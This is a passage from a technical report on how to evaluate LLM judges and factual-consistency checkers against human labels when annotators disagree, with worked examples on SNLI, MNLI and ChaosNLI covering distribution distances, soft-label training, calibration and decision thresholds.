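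Close votes are as easy for a judge here as in the usual test. Take the pair labelled E E E N N again, and suppose the model chooses neutral:

- If the test leaves out someone who chose entailment, that person and the model each agree with two of the remaining four people.
- If it leaves out someone who chose neutral, that person and the model each agree with one of the remaining four.

On this 3–2 pair, the model ties with all five annotators even though it chooses the minority label. If it chooses entailment, it ties with three and does better than the other two. A model that picks between the two labels at random therefore never does worse than any annotator on a 3–2 pair. On a unanimous pair, a model that chooses the wrong label does worse than all five.

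The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how Claude 3 Sonnet would have done. On MNLI, the five annotators would beat Claude by an average of 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on how often Claude chose the third label on the closest votes. Claude would probably pass with the 10-point allowance for crowd workers, even though it disagrees with one in nine unanimous labels. On SNLI the gap would be 9 to 15 points, so Claude might well fail. These estimates are rough because the real test compares the model with each annotator separately, which requires knowing who gave each label.

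Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test for categories always gives the majority label. The test therefore suits researchers who want a single answer for each item, but a judge gets no credit for recognising that people disagree.

They tried six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets, and the results varied by task. On SummEval, most models passed when rating the coherence and relevance of summaries, but most failed when rating consistency with the source, which is the task this report is about. Giving the models four examples in the prompt often helped, and two models then passed on SummEval as a whole.

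### A test that doesn't need the same annotators

Different people labelled different pairs in SNLI and MNLI, as is common in crowdsourced data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, designed a replacement test for this situation. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each item.
2. Calculate alpha for these labels.
3. Replace one of the three labels for each item with the model's label, and calculate alpha again.
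4. Repeat this several hundred times with new random samples.

The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, replacing a label lowers alpha by less than a tenth of the difference between the human alpha and 1. If the human alpha is 0.70, for example, this margin is 0.03.

The test did well on images with known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

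This test is unreliable when applied separately to unanimous and disputed pairs. On unanimous pairs the human alpha is 1, so the margin is zero and even a perfect judge can't pass. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge giving random labels could pass when the human alpha was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. MNLI's closest votes have an alpha of 0.04.

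### How do current models do?

Omar and colleagues tested 11 models on 300 items from ChaosNLI. The original annotators' votes were close on all of ChaosNLI's SNLI and MNLI pairs. The table gives alpha for panels of two people and one model.

| Panel | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Three people | 0.28 |
| Two people and Qwen3 14B | 0.32 |
| Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 |
| Two people and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 |
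| Two people and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 |
| Two people and GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.26 |
| Two people and Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 |

The differences are small, and a model with 14 billion parameters did as well as Google's and OpenAI's much more recent ones. This doesn't show that the models are equally good at inference, because one of the three pairings in each panel is between two people, which reduces the model's effect on alpha. People also disagree so much on these sentence pairs that a better judge could raise alpha only a little. Alpha could fall to about 0.21 and still be within the margin, and even the smallest model's average was above that.

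The human alpha of 0.28 also supports the point about sorting. For MNLI pairs with equally close votes, the original annotators' alpha was only 0.04. ChaosNLI's annotators are new people, whose labels played no part in selecting the pairs, and they agreed noticeably more. (The 300 items may include some from ChaosNLI's other task, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.)

Models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt across all 20 of Omar and colleagues' datasets. These datasets also include images, audio and video. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 with at least one prompt. The result depended more on the dataset than on the model, so a judge that passes on one kind of text may fail on another.

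Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, collected labels from 32 models for ChaosNLI's pairs and compared them with the proportions in which people had chosen each label. Together, the models matched those proportions about as closely as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, and 3.8 on SNLI. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind would raise these figures only to 2.4 and 4.0, because the models tend to differ from people in the same direction and their errors don't cancel out. Five models' votes are therefore not equivalent to the five human votes in SNLI and MNLI.

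ChaosNLI has almost none of the evidence needed to repeat the 2024 comparison, because none of its SNLI and MNLI pairs had unanimous labels. Current models may make far fewer mistakes on unanimously labeled pairs than Claude 3 Sonnet did, but their ChaosNLI results can't show whether they do.

### When a judge and a person disagree, who is wrong?

Elangovan and colleagues treat people's labels as the ground truth, so they count a model's departure from a unanimous label as a mistake. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that human labels should not automatically take precedence. The three researchers and 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, classified 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks.

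Their method avoids giving people an automatic perfect score on unanimous items. They set aside one person's label and call a text clear if the other two labels agree, and ambiguous if they don't. Then they compare the models' labels with the one they set aside. In the seven tasks on which people agreed most, the models matched that label on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people.

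Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and unclear instructions cause much of the disagreement between models and people. For one task, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between people, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with people reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

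This is good evidence that some apparent model errors are disputes about the task, but weaker evidence that models can replace careful annotators. The three human coders were the researchers themselves, who had no training or practice round and did not discuss difficult cases. A trained team would probably agree more, which would set a higher standard for the models.

The SNLI examples contain both kinds of disagreement. Llama did not label the claim that the dogs were swimming among the boats as entailed. That is defensible, and a stricter instruction might have led people to the same answer. But no reasonable instruction would make it uncertain whether three women walking past a building are travelling on foot. Sorting by votes picks out both pairs, but a researcher still has to read them to decide which label to trust.

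## How should a checker be scored when annotators disagree?

The best score depends on how the checker will be used. If it only has to accept or flag each sentence, researchers can compare its decisions with the share of people who think the source supports the sentence. If it also has to predict how people's labels will split, researchers can measure how far its probabilities are from the distribution of those labels, but they need far more than five labels per sentence. Models from 2020 and earlier predicted these distributions badly, and more recent language models capture them only partly unless trained to.

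### Four ways to score a disputed pair

For the SNLI pair about the parachute, three of the original five annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, and ChaosNLI's 100 annotators later split 50–50. Suppose two checkers both choose entailment, but one gives entailment, neutral and contradiction the probabilities (1, 0, 0) and the other gives them (0.6, 0.4, 0).

| Scoring method | First checker | Second checker | What the method loses |
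|---|---|---|---|
| Match the majority of the five votes | right | right | the difference between a sure answer and a doubtful one |
| Drop pairs with fewer than four matching votes | no score | no score | borderline cases |
| Accept any label with at least two votes | right | right | the choice between entailment and neutral |
| Compare with the 100 annotators' distribution | distance 0.46 | distance 0.07 | a simple verdict |

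The first method is the usual one and works well where annotators agree. On close votes, it counts an answer as wrong even if two of the five annotators gave it.

Dropping disputed pairs gives cleaner labels, but five votes don't identify those pairs reliably. If people in general are evenly split between two labels, at least four of five annotators will still agree 37.5% of the time, so many of the most divided pairs would stay in the test. Dropping disputed pairs also removes borderline sentences of the kind a checker will meet in use.

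Accepting any label with real support avoids marking a reasonable minority answer wrong. But if entailment and neutral both count as correct for a pair, a consistency checker is right whether it answers "supported" or "not supported", so the pair adds a point to every checker's score. Five votes are also too few to test for real support reliably. A view held by 30% of people gets at least two votes out of five only 47% of the time.

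### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The fourth method needs a measure of how far the checker's probabilities are from people's. One option is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the share of people who chose a label and q is the checker's probability for it, then

KL(p, q) = Σ p ln(p / q),

where the sum runs over the labels that at least one person chose. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If the checker gives no probability at all to a label that someone chose, it is infinite, so one overconfident answer can ruin an average.

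The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q) / 2:

distance = √[ ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m) ].

For the parachute pair, p is (0.5, 0.5, 0). With the first checker's answer of (1, 0, 0), the midpoint is (0.75, 0.25, 0), and the calculation has three steps:

1. KL(p, m) = 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.144.
2. KL(q, m) = 1 × ln(1 / 0.75) = 0.288.
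3. The average of the two is 0.216, and its square root is 0.46.

The table adds two other possible answers.

| Checker's probabilities | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.46 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A checker that ignores its input and assigns each label a probability of one third scores better here than one that assigns entailment a probability of 1, even though the first puts a third of its probability on contradiction, which no annotator chose.

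Papers calculate this distance differently, so published figures are easy to misread. The figures here use natural logarithms, so the distance can't exceed 0.83. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1, and the first checker's distance would be 0.56 instead of 0.46. Some papers also report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance.

### Why five labels are too few

With only five votes per pair, the Jensen-Shannon distance can be smaller for the less accurate checker. Suppose 90% of people would choose entailment for a pair and 10% would choose neutral. One checker predicts those shares, and another is certain of entailment. The table shows each checker's distance from the shares in a random sample of five votes.

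| Five votes | How often | Distance of the accurate checker | Distance of the overconfident checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 59% | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 33% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 3–2 | 7% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Average over all outcomes | | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The overconfident checker scores better on average, because five votes usually show more agreement than there really is. Testing on more pairs of this kind wouldn't help, since each would have the same problem. Collecting 100 votes per pair would help, because the vote shares would then usually be close to 90% and 10%.

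Another solution is a proper scoring rule, which rewards true probabilities even when the votes are few. One such rule adds up the squared differences between the checker's probabilities and the vote shares, so lower scores are better. In the same example, the accurate checker would average 0.036 and the overconfident one 0.056. Scores on individual pairs would still be noisy, but the noise would average out over many pairs.

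Five votes can also be enough to compare averages between large sets of items. Riedler and colleagues had 21 annotators compare captions with photographs, and three of the annotators were also co-authors. Without those three annotators' votes, each pair had three to five votes left, and average disagreement was still about the same for captions and photographs.

### How the models of 2020 did

Nie and colleagues compared nine models with the distributions of annotators' labels in ChaosNLI. The models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and similar systems, all trained on SNLI and MNLI together. The results are old, but they give a baseline for later work.

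| Jensen-Shannon distance from the 100 annotators | SNLI pairs | MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One third for every label | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Best model | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Second group of people | 0.06 | 0.07 |

On the MNLI pairs, no model came closer to the distribution of annotators' labels than a uniform guess did. Much of the reason is probably that nearly all the training pairs have one label each, so the models learned to put most of their probability on a single answer.

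A model's accuracy on the majority label also didn't track how well it predicted the distribution of labels. RoBERTa-large was the most accurate model on the MNLI pairs, but its distance of 0.31 was no better than any other model's. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had the lowest accuracy but the best KL divergence, perhaps only because its predictions were less confident.

Nie and colleagues then sorted the pairs into five groups by the entropy of the human labels. The models' accuracy was about 0.9 in the group where people agreed most and about 0.5 in the group where they were most divided. The researchers question whether improving accuracy on the divided pairs is worthwhile, because a few votes can decide the majority label. They recommend scoring models against the distribution of human labels instead.

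### Training on the split

A model can learn directly from how annotators' votes split. If three annotators vote for entailment and two for neutral, the pair's target is (1, 0, 0) in ordinary training and (0.6, 0.4, 0) in soft-label training. The loss is −Σ p ln q, where p is the target and q is the model's probability for each label. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares.

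Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested how many votes this takes, using small photographs that people had sorted into ten classes. They compared training on soft labels with training on one randomly drawn vote per image in each pass through the data. On average, the two methods have the same objective. The table gives the loss against the full human distribution (lower is better).

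| Labels used in training | Soft labels | One random vote at a time | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 votes per image | 0.586 | 0.560 | – |
| 10 votes per image | 0.579 | 0.549 | – |
| Full distribution | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.728 |

With the full distribution, the two methods tied, and both did much better than training on the majority label. With five or ten votes, soft labels did worse, perhaps because the model memorised inaccurate vote shares. The comparison with few votes used only five training runs per setting, and the same numbers may not apply to sentence pairs. Still, the result suggests caution about treating five NLI votes as an exact target.

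Researchers usually measure calibration to check whether a model's confidence is justified. If a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. The standard measure, expected calibration error, is a poor fit where people disagree. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) points out that it uses only the most likely label's probability, not the rest of the distribution. The paper uses KL divergence instead.

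A second problem remains even if a checker has only two possible answers. Suppose people split 60–40 on every sentence in a test, and a checker predicts exactly 60–40 each time. Its top answer always matches the majority, so it is scored as correct 100% of the time with a confidence of 60%. Its expected calibration error would be 40 percentage points, even though it predicted the split exactly.

### Do current language models predict how people will split?

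Xu and Jurgens, who reviewed more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, find that the field is moving towards predicting distributions. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that recent work finds general language models only partly match human disagreement, with differences between models. On mathematical sentence pairs, *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models' labels varied less than people's. It also confirmed an earlier finding that larger models come closer to the human distribution, but are still further from it than two groups of people are from each other.

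How much people disagree with each other depends heavily on the task, so a checker's distance from people's labels means little unless it is compared with the distance between two groups of people. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.47 between GPT-5's labels and people's, compared with 0.35 between two groups of people and 0.39 between several models combined and people.

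Reasoning before answering helps a little. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI and recorded their probabilities before and after they reasoned. Six models diverged less from people's labels after reasoning, on both the SNLI and the MNLI pairs. Divergence after reasoning ranged from 0.115 to 0.127 on SNLI and from 0.072 to 0.083 on MNLI. (These divergences aren't directly comparable with Nie and colleagues' distances.) Accuracy rose for all seven models on SNLI but fell for five of them on MNLI.

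They then gave each model reasoning written by another model. On MNLI, the reasoning accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy, so models given the same reasoning nearly always reached similar accuracy. It accounted for only 9% of the variation in divergence, while the choice of model accounted for 83%. Reasoning determines which label a model picks but has much less effect on how the model divides the remaining probability.

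Training on human distributions makes a larger difference. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write out a probability for each label. The reward rose as these probabilities came closer to the share of ChaosNLI's annotators who chose each label.

| Training | Jensen-Shannon distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
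| Rewarded for the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Rewarded for matching the distribution | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| The same, with more weight on divided pairs | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Training on the majority label made the model more accurate but moved it further from the distribution. Training on the distribution improved both. (The distances may use base-2 logarithms, so they are best compared only with one another.)

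The improvement in the last row is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues multiply the reward by the pair's entropy so that pairs that annotators disagree on count for more. But their training method compares several answers to the same pair and rescales the rewards by their spread, so multiplying all the rewards for a pair by the same number should change almost nothing. The improvement could be due to variation between training runs.

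The 2025 edition of the Learning with Disagreements shared task, a public competition, included 500 MNLI pairs from VariErr. In the first task, teams predicted the share of the four annotators who had chosen each label for each pair. In the second, they predicted each annotator's labels. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report the results in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. They scored the first task by Manhattan distance, which is based on the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. Lower scores are better for both tasks.

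| System | Approach | Distance for shares | Error for individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| twinhter | BERT-based model that knows which annotator it is predicting | 0.233 | 0.124 |
| Uncertain Mis(Takes) | measures how much 128 machine-written explanations of a pair differ | 0.308 | – |
| DeMeVa | language model that sees examples of each annotator's labels | 0.382 | 0.228 |
| Opt-ICL | language model with further training and similar examples | 0.449 | 0.270 |
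| Baseline | most frequent answer | 0.595 | 0.345 |
| Baseline | random answer | 0.676 | 0.497 |

The first two systems tied for first on shares because the difference between them was not statistically significant. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa led overall across the competition's four datasets, but the smaller BERT-based system beat them on NLI.

These scores give little evidence of how well a system would predict the judgments of new annotators. The same four annotators labelled the training and test pairs, so a system could learn their habits. The three systems with scores in both columns also used the annotators' written explanations, which a checker in use would not have for a new sentence.

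### When both answers seem acceptable

A label distribution still omits each annotator's own uncertainty, because annotators usually have to choose one label. ChaosNLI instructed uncertain workers to "just choose the best category you believe the statement should be in". A vote for entailment could therefore come from someone who thought neutral was just as reasonable.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking people to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They call this a response set. Two sentences can have the same votes and very different response sets:

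- For one sentence, 60% of people accept only "supported" and 40% accept only "not supported".
- For another, 20% accept only "supported" and 80% accept both answers. If those who accept both choose at random, 60% of the votes again go to "supported".

Only 60% of people find "supported" acceptable for the first sentence, but everyone does for the second. Collecting more votes would not reveal the difference.

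An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, expresses this as a formula:

O = F(Eθ).

Here θ is the distribution of the response sets people would give if they read carefully. E adds their mistakes, and F turns each set into a single choice. Researchers normally see only O, the final votes.

Scoring checkers by how often they match people's votes can select the wrong one. Suppose a test has 100 sentences, and both "supported" and "unsupported" are acceptable answers for 30 of them. When people have to choose, they call all 30 supported. Checker A gets the 70 clear sentences right but calls the 30 doubtful ones unsupported, so it matches people's votes on 70 sentences. Checker B gets 14 of the clear sentences wrong but calls the doubtful ones supported, so it matches on 86. The usual test would select B, even though B gave 14 unacceptable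 answers and A gave none.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. In one comparison, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth under forced choices. They give factuality, toxicity, helpfulness and relevance as examples of tasks with more than one acceptable answer. The 31% is the largest gap on any task, so it is not an estimate for consistency checking.

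SNLI and MNLI have only forced-choice ratings, where an annotator picks one label per item, and no response sets, which include every label the annotator considers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues say that collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items is enough to estimate the response sets for the rest reasonably well. If that isn't possible, they recommend measuring agreement by Jensen-Shannon divergence. VariErr is closer to what their method requires because its annotators could give several labels.

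### Turning a distribution into a decision

A practical objection to scoring distributions at all is that a checker in use has to accept or flag each sentence, and even a perfect prediction that people will split 60–40 doesn't determine which to do. Someone has to decide what share of people must see support before the checker accepts a sentence. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy decision. Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, uses a cutoff of 50%.

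The costs of the two kinds of error can guide the choice. Let s be the share of people who think the source supports a sentence. Suppose accepting it has a cost a for each person who sees no support, and flagging it has a cost b for each person who does. Accepting then costs (1 − s)a and flagging costs sb, so accepting is cheaper when

s > a / (a + b).

If accepting an unsupported sentence is as serious as rejecting a supported one, the threshold is 0.5, so scoring against the majority is reasonable once neutral and contradiction count as one label. If accepting an unsupported sentence is four times as serious, as it might be in a medical summary, the threshold is 0.8.

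The table applies three thresholds to pairs from ChaosNLI.

| Pair | Share choosing entailment | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrin's pistols | 94% | accept | accept | accept |
| Magnet schools | 81% | accept | accept | flag |
| Sir James's nod | 63% | accept | flag | flag |
| Parachute | 50% | borderline | flag | flag |
| Headphones | 7% | flag | flag | flag |

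To score a checker, researchers apply the same threshold to its entailment probability and count how often its decision matches the one in the table. At a threshold of 0.8, the two checkers from the start of the section no longer get the same result on the parachute pair. The one that gave entailment a probability of 1 wrongly accepts the sentence, while the one that gave it 0.6 correctly flags the sentence.

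A checker can closely predict the share of people who see support and still make the wrong decision. If the share is 82% and the checker predicts 78%, it is only four points off but falls on the wrong side of an 80% threshold. A checker that predicts 99% is 17 points off but makes the right decision. A test for a particular use therefore has to count correct decisions, whatever else it measures.

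Five votes can support such decisions when support for entailment is far from the threshold. With five votes, a threshold of 0.8 means at least four must be for entailment. A pair with 94% support would meet that threshold 97% of the time. But the Sir James pair, with 63% support, would also meet it 39% of the time, so pairs nearer the threshold need more annotators.

The share of annotators who judge a claim to be supported is also a poor guide if many of them missed an invented detail, so researchers should point annotators to the relevant passage before counting their votes.
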